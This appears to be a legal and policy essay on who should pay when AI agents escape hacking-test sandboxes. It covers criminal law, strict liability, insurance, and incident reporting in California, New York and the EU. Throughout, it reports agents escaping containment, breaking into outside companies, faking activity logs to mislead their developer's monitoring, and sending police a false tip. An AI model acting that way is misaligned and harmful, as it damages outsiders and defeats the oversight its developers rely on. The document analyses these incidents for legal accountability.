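Suppose that in March a developer's agents escape from a hacking test through a flaw in a package server. They reach the internet but don't break into any systems. A security engineer reports the flaw, and the manager in charge of testing reads the report. In April the manager needs results before a product launch and reruns the test with the same server and instructions. This time an agent escapes and overwrites the tile wholesaler's orders. Repairing the records costs $9,000.

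Under current law, the wholesaler's data was damaged, and the repair bill is above the $5,000 threshold for a felony. The manager knew about the flaw and ignored it to save time, which is good evidence of recklessness, and the engineer's report would help a great deal to prove it. But the prosecution would probably fail because it must also prove that the access was intentional. The manager wanted the agent to stay inside the test, and the report would do very little to show otherwise.

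Under the bill, prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone wanted the agent to get out. The manager's decision would probably count as reckless, and a jury would have little trouble calling the precautions unreasonable. The choice between those two standards matters more when the developer has made some effort:

| What the developer did | Current CFAA | Bill, if it requires recklessness | Bill, if it requires reasonable precautions |
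|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen no escapes and used a well-tested sandbox | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Fixed the known flaw but did not monitor the next test | Not guilty | Doubtful | Possibly guilty |
| Ran the test again unchanged | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Ran it unchanged after agents had entered outsiders' computers in almost every earlier run | Arguable | Guilty | Guilty |

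OpenAI's restart on 7 July, after repairs but without its reasoning monitors, is closest to the second row. Letting the test continue after the June alert was closer to running it again unchanged, though it is unclear whether the on-call staff understood the danger.

### Objections to criminal liability

One objection is that fear of prosecution would discourage safety testing. Testers normally give a model hacking tools and remove its filters, but a prosecutor could call those choices reckless. Small testing firms might leave the business because their staff would risk prison over another company's model.

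In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning access to a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw. The department wrote the policy with people who examine other organisations' systems in mind, and an agent that breaks into Hugging Face to find out how its own test is scored would not obviously qualify. Congress could write a similar exception for AI testing, limited to developers that seal the network and monitor the agents, which they can do without spoiling the test results. A recklessness standard would also spare most careful testers from liability, whereas under a negligence standard a jury could find them liable in hindsight.

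Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the test. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. But a memo showing that the company identified the package server as a weak point and approved the test anyway would be the prosecution's best evidence.

Liability could also discourage companies from looking for incidents and disclosing them. Ohm compared the published reports on OpenAI's incidents to a confession, and Anthropic found its own first incidents only by searching old test runs. If each discovery makes the next incident look "knowing", as Kajunju suggests, a company has a reason not to search. Not searching would protect a company less under the developer standard that 葉 describes, because it could be liable for what it should have known. The company would still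 have a reason to keep quiet about what it found, and only a duty to report would address that. Congress could also bar prosecutors from using a company's promptly filed report as evidence against it.

Bailey raised a different problem with Johnson. Computer crime laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used, so he is unsure that an amendment aimed at AI agents would help. Congress could instead make it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access with any software. But a rule that broad might catch a researcher whose web crawler accidentally entered a private database, and critics have long complained that the CFAA covers too much.

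The Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more concerned about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar argument. President Trump also favours restraint in regulating AI. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House, which he called "morally binding".

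Hawley responds that liability would push companies to make safer products. The bill, as the press describes it, would not limit how powerful a model can be or how quickly a company can build one. Sealing a test network costs little compared with training a model, so the direct effect on competition should be small. The China argument would be stronger if weak prosecutions led developers to delay tests or releases. That risk is another reason to require recklessness before anyone faces prison.

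## Strict liability: making developers pay whatever care they took

Under strict liability, a victim mainly has to show that the developer's agent caused the damage. A victim suing for negligence has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and a prosecutor has to prove what the developer's staff knew or intended.

Making developers pay has support in the Trump administration, which otherwise opposes new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that liability would work better than regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But they mean existing liability law, which mostly offers a hacked outsider negligence claims. Weil, the Houston law professor, warns that existing law might leave nobody liable for an agent's conduct even where a person would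 be guilty of a crime for the same conduct (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

American courts could impose strict liability by extending an old doctrine about dangerous activities, or Congress could do it by statute. The European Union has a new product liability law that applies from 9 December 2026.

### Is an AI hacking test like blasting?

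Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Some states, including California, use an older list of factors that also lets judges consider the activity's value to the community.

Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, compares advanced AI to dynamite in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Builders need blasting for tunnels and mines, but debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful they are. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails are imperfect, so Porcaro concludes that no amount of care can eliminate the risk to digital infrastructure. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person using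 it jointly and severally liable, which means a victim could collect the full amount from either. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

Weil argues for strict liability at greater length in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review. He is mainly concerned with advanced systems whose abilities their developers cannot reliably predict or control.

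The 2026 incidents only partly support this argument. Anthropic believes that its own would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, and OpenAI's agents got out in July through the same server that agents had used in May. Both look like ordinary carelessness. A developer would certainly cite a 1990 case in which a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a chemical company whose toxic cargo had leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was good enough.

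The victim could reply that OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown software flaws. Developers run these tests to see how well a model finds such flaws, and no inspection of a sandbox can guarantee that it has none. Some risk therefore remains after reasonable care, though probably not much if the test network has no physical or indirect route to the internet.

Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how a court describes it. Many people use AI, but few organisations run hacking agents with safeguards removed. The doctrine therefore has a better chance if courts apply it only to those tests than if they follow Porcaro's proposal and apply it to "advanced AI".

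The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. Physical harm means bodily injury or damage to land or tangible objects, and Porcaro concedes that financial loss and data theft have traditionally not counted. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a hack has physical effects, and that state legislatures could adopt the idea. Legislation seems the more realistic way to cover a case like Hugging Face's. The Institute for Law & AI has told senators that courts may be slow to respond to AI because they can only decide the cases in front of them.

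Ohm, the Georgetown professor, would limit strict liability to deaths and serious injuries. That would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators, but not the known testing incidents, none of which is reported to have physically hurt anyone. For other harms, he told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already provide a basis for holding companies accountable, Roll Call reported. He also proposed a right for consumers to sue over cyberattacks, which would help some individuals but might not help hacked companies, since they are not consumers in the usual sense.

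### What the CLAIM Act would change

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Her press release, republished by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that these suits would be for damages. Neither of the California suits against OpenAI asks for damages.

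Stanciuc reports that the draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. If that is accurate, the act would impose strict liability as lawyers normally define it. Congress could make it easier to sue without imposing strict liability, for example by giving victims more time to file or by presuming that the developer was careless unless it proves otherwise.

Congress could make a developer pay for any harm its agent causes, or only for harm caused by behaviour that would be wrongful in a human, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing. The word "misconduct" in the title suggests the narrower rule, but this is not clear from the published descriptions.

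The choice between the two forms would rarely matter in a hacking test. If the agent guesses the tile wholesaler's password and overwrites its orders, the developer pays under both forms, because a human who did that would be a wrongdoer. If the agent instead opens a public page on the wholesaler's website and an unknown bug wipes the database, the developer pays only under the broader form, because a human visitor would have done nothing wrong.

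Another option for Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers, including on grounds of strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Ordinary product liability requires a sale or distribution, which a test does not involve. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill includes in its definition of a developer someone who builds an AI system for their own commercial use. That would make it harder for a developer to argue that the law did not cover a model it had never released. The heading of the main liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", which is broad enough to include a hacked company.

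### The EU directive leaves out most testing victims

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a product is defective, its manufacturer must pay for the damage even if the manufacturer was not careless. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

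Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer could try to use it for a new kind of escape, but that would be harder once reports of several such escapes had been published.

The directive generally doesn't cover a model that is still being tested, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has neither placed on the EU market nor put into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business. Putting it into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, without having sold it beforehand. A test on a developer's own machines in California meets neither definition. If the developer ran the test in Paris, a victim could argue that the test was itself a commercial use, and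 the developer would answer that testing comes before use. Courts have not yet had to decide this.

Companies cannot claim under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons. It also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face would therefore get nothing, and neither would the tile wholesaler, even if the wholesaler were a sole trader. But a student who lost family photographs to an agent already on sale in Europe could have a claim.

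Hacked companies in Europe instead have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

The directive's rules on evidence would help someone harmed by AI testing more than its rules on liability. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An American legislature could adopt these rules for testing incidents without adopting the directive's limits on who can sue.

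| | Abnormally dangerous activity | CLAIM Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Existing doctrine, untested for AI hacking tests | Discussion draft | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| What the victim must prove besides causation and damage | That the activity qualifies | Unclear, but reportedly not carelessness | A defect |
| Does it cover a model under test? | Possibly | Probably, if the model acts as an agent | Usually not |
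| Can a hacked company claim? | Yes, for physical harm | Probably | No |
| Does it cover overwritten business records? | Doubtful | Unclear | No |

### What a liability rule does to the decision to run a test

Liability exists partly to compensate people who are harmed, but economists are more interested in how the prospect of paying damages changes what a company does beforehand.

The usual starting point is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss if the accident happens (L). When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, its burden should be compared with the harm it can be expected to prevent.

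Suppose a hacking test is worth $160,000 to a developer. If the developer runs it on a network with some internet access, the expected harm to outsiders is $500,000 (for example, a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million loss). Sealing the network costs $100,000 and cuts the expected harm to $100,000. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

| | Value of test | Cost of sealing | Expected outside harm | Result for society |
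|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed test | 160 | 100 | 100 | −40 |
| Unsealed test | 160 | 0 | 500 | −340 |

Sealing the network costs $100,000 and prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it open is negligent. Under a negligence rule, a developer that runs the test will seal the network. It then pays nothing for the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, which falls on strangers, because it has taken reasonable care. The developer makes $60,000, so it runs the test even though the test costs society $40,000 more than it is worth.

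Under strict liability the developer also has to pay for the remaining harm. It would lose $40,000 on a sealed test and $340,000 on an unsealed one, so it runs neither test, which is the best result for society.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proved in 1980 that negligence and strict liability both lead companies to take the right precautions if courts set the standard of care correctly and victims can collect. Only strict liability also leads them to carry out the right amount of a dangerous activity. Under negligence, a jury could in principle find that running a test at all was careless, but courts rarely do so because they would have to know what each test was worth to the developer.

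That advantage depends on victims finding out who harmed them. Suppose they can trace only one harm in five to the developer. Its expected damages for an unsealed test fall from $500,000 to $100,000, leaving a profit of $60,000. Sealing the network would now save it only $80,000 in damages, less than the $100,000 cost of sealing. So it runs the test unsealed, and society loses $340,000.

| Rule | Developer's result, sealed | Developer's result, unsealed | What it does | Result for society |
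|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | +60 | −340 | Seals and runs the test | −40 |
| Strict liability | −40 | −340 | Does not run it | 0 |
| Strict liability, one harm in five traced | +40 | +60 | Runs it unsealed | −340 |
| The same, with fivefold damages | −40 | −340 | Does not run it | 0 |

Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when victims trace so few harms to the developer. A developer that seals its network is not liable under negligence, so it would make $60,000 whether it sealed the network or left it open, and would have no financial reason to choose one over the other. If victims traced only one harm in six, it would leave the network open.

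In theory, fivefold damages solve the problem. The developer pays one time in five but pays five times the loss, so on average it pays for all the harm. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford recommended this method in 1998, with damages equal to the loss divided by the probability that the defendant will have to pay for it. That probability is hard to estimate because undetected incidents are not counted. Anthropic found its January break-in only after seven months and two searches, so the share that victims trace on their own could be very low.

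### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

The example assumes that the developer should pay. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the least-cost avoider. Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff argued that a court only has to decide who was in the best position to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents and act on the result. The court need not work out which precaution was worth taking.

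In OpenAI's July test, that was clearly the developer, which controlled the tasks, the instructions and the monitoring.

The contractor Irregular could have closed the internet connection in the tests it built, probably for very little money, but only Anthropic could have trained the model differently. A victim should therefore be able to recover damages from both companies, which can then dispute their shares or set them by contract.

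A developer testing its own model is also the deployer. When someone else runs the test, as the UK institute did, that organisation chooses the targets and the internet access, and may be able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. Once a model is on sale, its customers decide what it can reach. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it remains unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for their instructions. According to the National Law Review, the AI LEAD Act would let a deployer seek dismissal from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Dismissal makes sense if the model was badly built, but less so if a tester left it connected to the internet.

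Hugging Face and its users could have closed some of the gaps that the agents exploited, often cheaply. But an organisation does not know which weakness an agent will find, so if prevention were left to potential victims, each would have to guard against every weakness. If 10,000 organisations each spent $1,000 to protect themselves from one developer's tests, the total would be $10 million, a hundred times the cost of sealing the network in the example.

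Organisations need most of those protections against criminals anyway, and full compensation could make them less careful. Shavell's analysis allows for this by reducing a victim's damages if its own carelessness contributed to its loss. American courts generally do this under strict liability too. A company that left its database open without a password might recover half its loss, while one attacked through an unknown flaw would recover everything.

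The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a similar approach in a model bill. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. The bill would also void business-to-business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others.

That last rule would protect a small testing firm that had little choice about signing the contract. It would do less for victims, who can sue the developer whatever its contracts say. It might also weaken prevention. If Irregular can secure a network more cheaply than its customers can, a contract that makes it pay for failures gives it a good reason to secure the network.

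### The industry's case against paying for careful tests

Developers can object that strict liability makes them pay for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. They can also argue that it would discourage tests whose benefits go mostly to other people. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because he thinks it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders.

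Suppose that, in the same example, the test also saves other people $60,000 because the developer discovers a dangerous ability and blocks it before criminals can use it. A sealed test is now worth $220,000 to society and costs $200,000, so the developer should run it. But the developer would still lose $40,000 under strict liability and would cancel the test, whereas it would go ahead under negligence.

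Nobody has measured how much a typical hacking test benefits people other than the developer, so this objection could justify a great deal of testing or very little. The benefits are probably large when a developer learns that a model needs stronger safeguards before release, and smaller when the developer reruns a test to improve a model's score.

Even so, it makes little sense for the tile wholesaler to fund safety research. Under negligence, people who are hacked during a test bear the loss themselves if the developer took reasonable care. If a test benefits the public, a government can help pay for it, as Britain does by funding its own institute. Developers also get more of the benefit themselves if they have to pay for harm a model does after release, because good tests then save them money. Strict liability for tests alone would be a mistake, since a developer could reduce its bill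 by testing less and releasing the model anyway.

AI executives accepted part of the argument for liability in the safety commitment they signed at the White House in September. "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", it reads, according to Roll Call. But agreeing to develop AI safely doesn't commit a company to pay when its precautions fail.

Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise in which courts would keep negligence but borrow a rule from product liability for cases of obvious malfunction. If a model did something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The wholesaler would only have to show the jury that the agent broke in and wiped its orders. The developer, which has the logs, would then have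 a strong reason to produce them and explain its precautions.

This would remove much of the victim's difficulty with evidence while still letting a careful developer win. But it would give that developer no reason to cancel a sealed test that does more harm than good. That seems acceptable for ordinary hacking tests, because sealing removes most of the danger. The case for strict liability is stronger when a serious risk remains after sealing, as it might with a model that can find unknown flaws in the sandbox.

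### Financial losses and missing proof

Lawmakers who adopt strict liability still have to decide which losses it covers. In negligence cases, American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. Courts worried that one accident could otherwise lead to almost endless claims.

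Testing incidents are likely to cause many losses of this kind. Hugging Face had to pay for investigators and new credentials. If an agent had brought the site down, every company that relied on it could have lost sales. A sensible statute could cover the cost of investigation, repair and data restoration for the organisation whose systems the agent entered, but not the lost profits of businesses that depend on that organisation. The wholesaler could then recover its consultant's fees, but a builder who was waiting for the tiles could not claim for lost profits.

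AI testing can also harm people without any hacking. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing, Stanciuc reports. If police questioned someone because of such a tip, that person might lose a job or reputation without suffering any physical injury or property damage.

Strict liability doesn't help a victim that can't prove whose agent did the damage. For example, models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the same real business. California courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof in such cases. When two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man in the 1940s and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, the state's supreme court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot hadn't. A court might treat developers the same way if all of them had entered the victim's system. It couldn't if the victim didn't know that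 any of them had been there, so a duty to keep logs and notify victims may matter as much as the liability rule.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Strict liability and negligence can both fail to make a company take enough care, because bankruptcy limits what it pays under either rule to what it owns. Suppose a small developer has $50 million in assets and runs a test with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5,000, so it would refuse to spend $20,000 on a precaution that removed the risk completely.

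Large developers could pay for the damage from any testing incident seen so far, but not from the worst cases people fear. They could also limit what they would have to pay by moving dangerous tests into a separate company with few assets. Joint liability for the developer and the tester would make this less attractive.

Insurance can help if the law requires it. An insurer with $1 billion at stake has a reason to inspect the developer's sandbox and charge more if it is poor. The insurer also pays when the developer cannot. Weil favours compulsory cover that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

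However, insurers have been pulling back from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts much of the industry's standard wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Standard business liability policies in the United States cover injury and damage to tangible property but generally exclude lost electronic data. Many cyber insurance policies mainly protect the holder against attacks on its own systems, so a developer would need to check that its policy covers an attack by its agent on somebody else.

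Insurers also lack a long record of claims to base prices on. If Congress required $10 billion of coverage that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the tests. Congress could start with a lower amount and have the government cover the rest, as it has done for nuclear power.

Smaller developers would find compulsory insurance harder to afford, since much of the cost of an inspection is the same for a company of any size. Exempting them would be risky, because the damage an agent can do depends on the model and its connections, not on the size of its developer. It would be fairer to tie the requirement to the particular test, so that a start-up would pay little to run its agents on a sealed network and more to give them live internet access.

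Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, object that they cannot isolate someone else's test network, monitor the agents running on it or switch the model off. Whoever ran the test could usually have prevented an incident at the lowest cost. But the developer chose to publish the model, knowing that users could remove its safeguards. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a leading developer remains the manufacturer unless someone alters its model "substantially and unforeseeably". Removing safeguards is foreseeable, so an open-weight developer could remain liable for a long time. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists but not necessarily a large company that publishes a model to promote its business.

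A law that covered only testing could avoid most of this dispute by making the organisation that runs the test strictly liable. An open-weight developer would then be liable only for harm caused by its own tests.

### Weil's punitive damages after near misses

Weil proposes to address the bankruptcy problem by collecting some of the money earlier. He argues that if a developer risks a catastrophe it could never pay for, courts should add punitive damages when the same kind of conduct causes a smaller harm. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI is a possible example. It apparently reached only security firms, but a similar package could have reached hospitals or banks.

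Suppose each run of a test has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $10 billion. The developer has $1 billion, so $9 billion of the larger loss would go unpaid, an expected shortfall of $900,000 per run. The smaller incidents happen once in 100 runs on average, so a court would have to add $90 million in punitive damages to each one to make the developer pay for that shortfall.

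A developer facing a $90 million bill after a minor break-in would take rare disasters seriously. But the award depends on an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were ten times smaller, the right award would be $9 million, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles in the United States. Punitive damages normally require malice or a conscious disregard for others, and Weil would have to persuade courts or legislatures to drop that requirement. In 2003 the US Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. An award of 90 times the loss, based on harm that did not occur, would be very hard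 to defend. Fivefold damages for poor tracing would be easier to defend, because the punitive part is only four times the loss. California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so a small developer might be unable to pay them.

Strict liability also applies only when someone has been harmed. If an agent reaches the wholesaler's login page and goes no further, nobody can sue because nobody has suffered a loss, however dangerous the test was. A regulator could fine the developer instead.

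Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies on them to do. He calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers handle risks before harm occurs. Punitive damages would make the problem worse, because a company that published a frank account of a near miss would give plaintiffs evidence for a much larger award.

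Courts or legislatures could reduce that problem by applying the multiplier only when the developer failed to tell the victim promptly. A developer that reported a $1 million loss would pay $1 million. One that stayed silent and had a one-in-five chance of being found out would pay $5 million if caught, or $1 million on average. The multiplier would therefore have to be somewhat higher than five to make telling the victim cheaper.

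## Mandatory incident reporting in California, New York and the European Union

A hacked company cannot claim damages until it knows whose agent broke in. In 2026 most victims of testing incidents depended on the developer to tell them, and most of what the public knows comes from developers that chose to publish or from journalists who reported the incidents first. Laws that require developers to report incidents have been in force in California since January 2026 and take effect in New York on 1 January 2027. The European Union also requires reports from developers of the most powerful models. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for catastrophes, so they are poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks into a company but injures nobody.

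### Who has to report, and when

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) has no general exception for unreleased models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its models, so Anthropic would have to report a qualifying incident even if Irregular ran the test. A testing firm that trains no such models has no reporting duty of its own.

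New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers models developed or operated in New York and exempts academic research, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes that deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

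The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

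| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, for models developed or operated in the state | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Appears to follow California's four kinds | "Serious incidents" that lead to one of four kinds of harm |
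| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
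| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary | No practice yet; the new office can make rules | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

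A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion that fails to report an incident could be fined €300 million in the European Union and $1 million in California. SB 53's penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no fine if they don't.

### What California counts as an incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment, breaks into an outside company's systems and copies its data, but nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident that could apply.

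| Category in SB 53 | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody touched the weights and nobody was hurt. |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real | No, unless the loss is over $1 billion. |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No. The developer lost control, but nobody was hurt. |
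| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the agent hid what it was doing. |

California's definition therefore doesn't always require death or injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property loss, in a single incident. The statute lists cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes, and its definition of property includes intangible property, which could cover stolen data. The July attack on Hugging Face was the kind of event this category covers, but the harm was far below these thresholds.

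Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. A September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The fourth category is more difficult because it requires deception instead of harm. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports, from the METR study, that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did so to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, that is a deceptive technique used against the developer. The category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would falsify logs. The exception applies only to this category and only to tests of deception, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*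 is too broad in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining question is whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a stranger's servers, which is at least some evidence that it did. OpenAI could respond that the damage was modest and that its agents were pursuing a test score. The statute doesn't explain how much evidence is enough, so a reasonable lawyer could advise for or against reporting. If an agent breaks in without hiding anything from its developer, the statute clearly doesn't require a report.

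Another SB 53 requirement might have revealed some of this. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports, because the developer decides what to assess and could describe a weak sandbox in general terms without mentioning that an agent had exploited it to enter somebody's database.

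### The wider definition New York gave up

New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have counted certain events as incidents if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The events included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

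The hypothetical break-in meets both descriptions. The developer could still dispute the evidence of increased risk, but increased risk is much easier to establish than a death. The final Act appears to have replaced this definition with California's, so from January a New York developer will have to report a narrow set of events on a short deadline.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used nearly the same broad definition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right that its reporting duty would have applied. The bill would also have imposed audits and a shutdown requirement, which were more controversial.

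### Does the EU exempt models under test?

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results. The first two are death or serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, neither of which results from an ordinary data theft.

The third result is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so this could cover the theft of personal information. If the business that Claude Opus 4.7 entered had been European, the model's reading of email addresses and chat histories would have been a plausible case. Taking private source code, as OpenAI's agents did from Hugging Face, would not be a plausible case. The fourth result is serious harm to property or the environment. Overwriting a company's records might qualify, but copying them probably wouldn't.

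The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks, so its drafters evidently expected reports about hacking. But the code relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident and cannot broaden it, so a developer could argue that the deadline applies only if a breach also led to one of the four results.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the hacking in the July attack, so the prototype's actions probably fall outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model. If it was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion doesn't apply to its share of the attack, even though both models were taking the same test on the same machines.

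The exclusion does not cover testing in "real-world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests a deliberate trial. An official might argue that a test became a real-world test once the agent reached the internet, but that argument would be weak for an accidental escape. It is somewhat stronger for an exercise like the UK institute's, where the testers chose to leave the internet connected.

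A regulator could also cite guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, which treat the duties for systemic-risk models as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. A developer preparing a model for the EU market might therefore have to report an incident that happened before the model's release. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they would not help the regulator if the model never goes on sale. So the exemption removes the reporting duty for pure prototypes, leaves it in place for models already on the market, and makes it uncertain for models being prepared for release. The EU's product liability directive leaves a similar gap.

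### What happened to the 2026 incidents

No developer is publicly known to have filed a report under SB 53 about a 2026 testing incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

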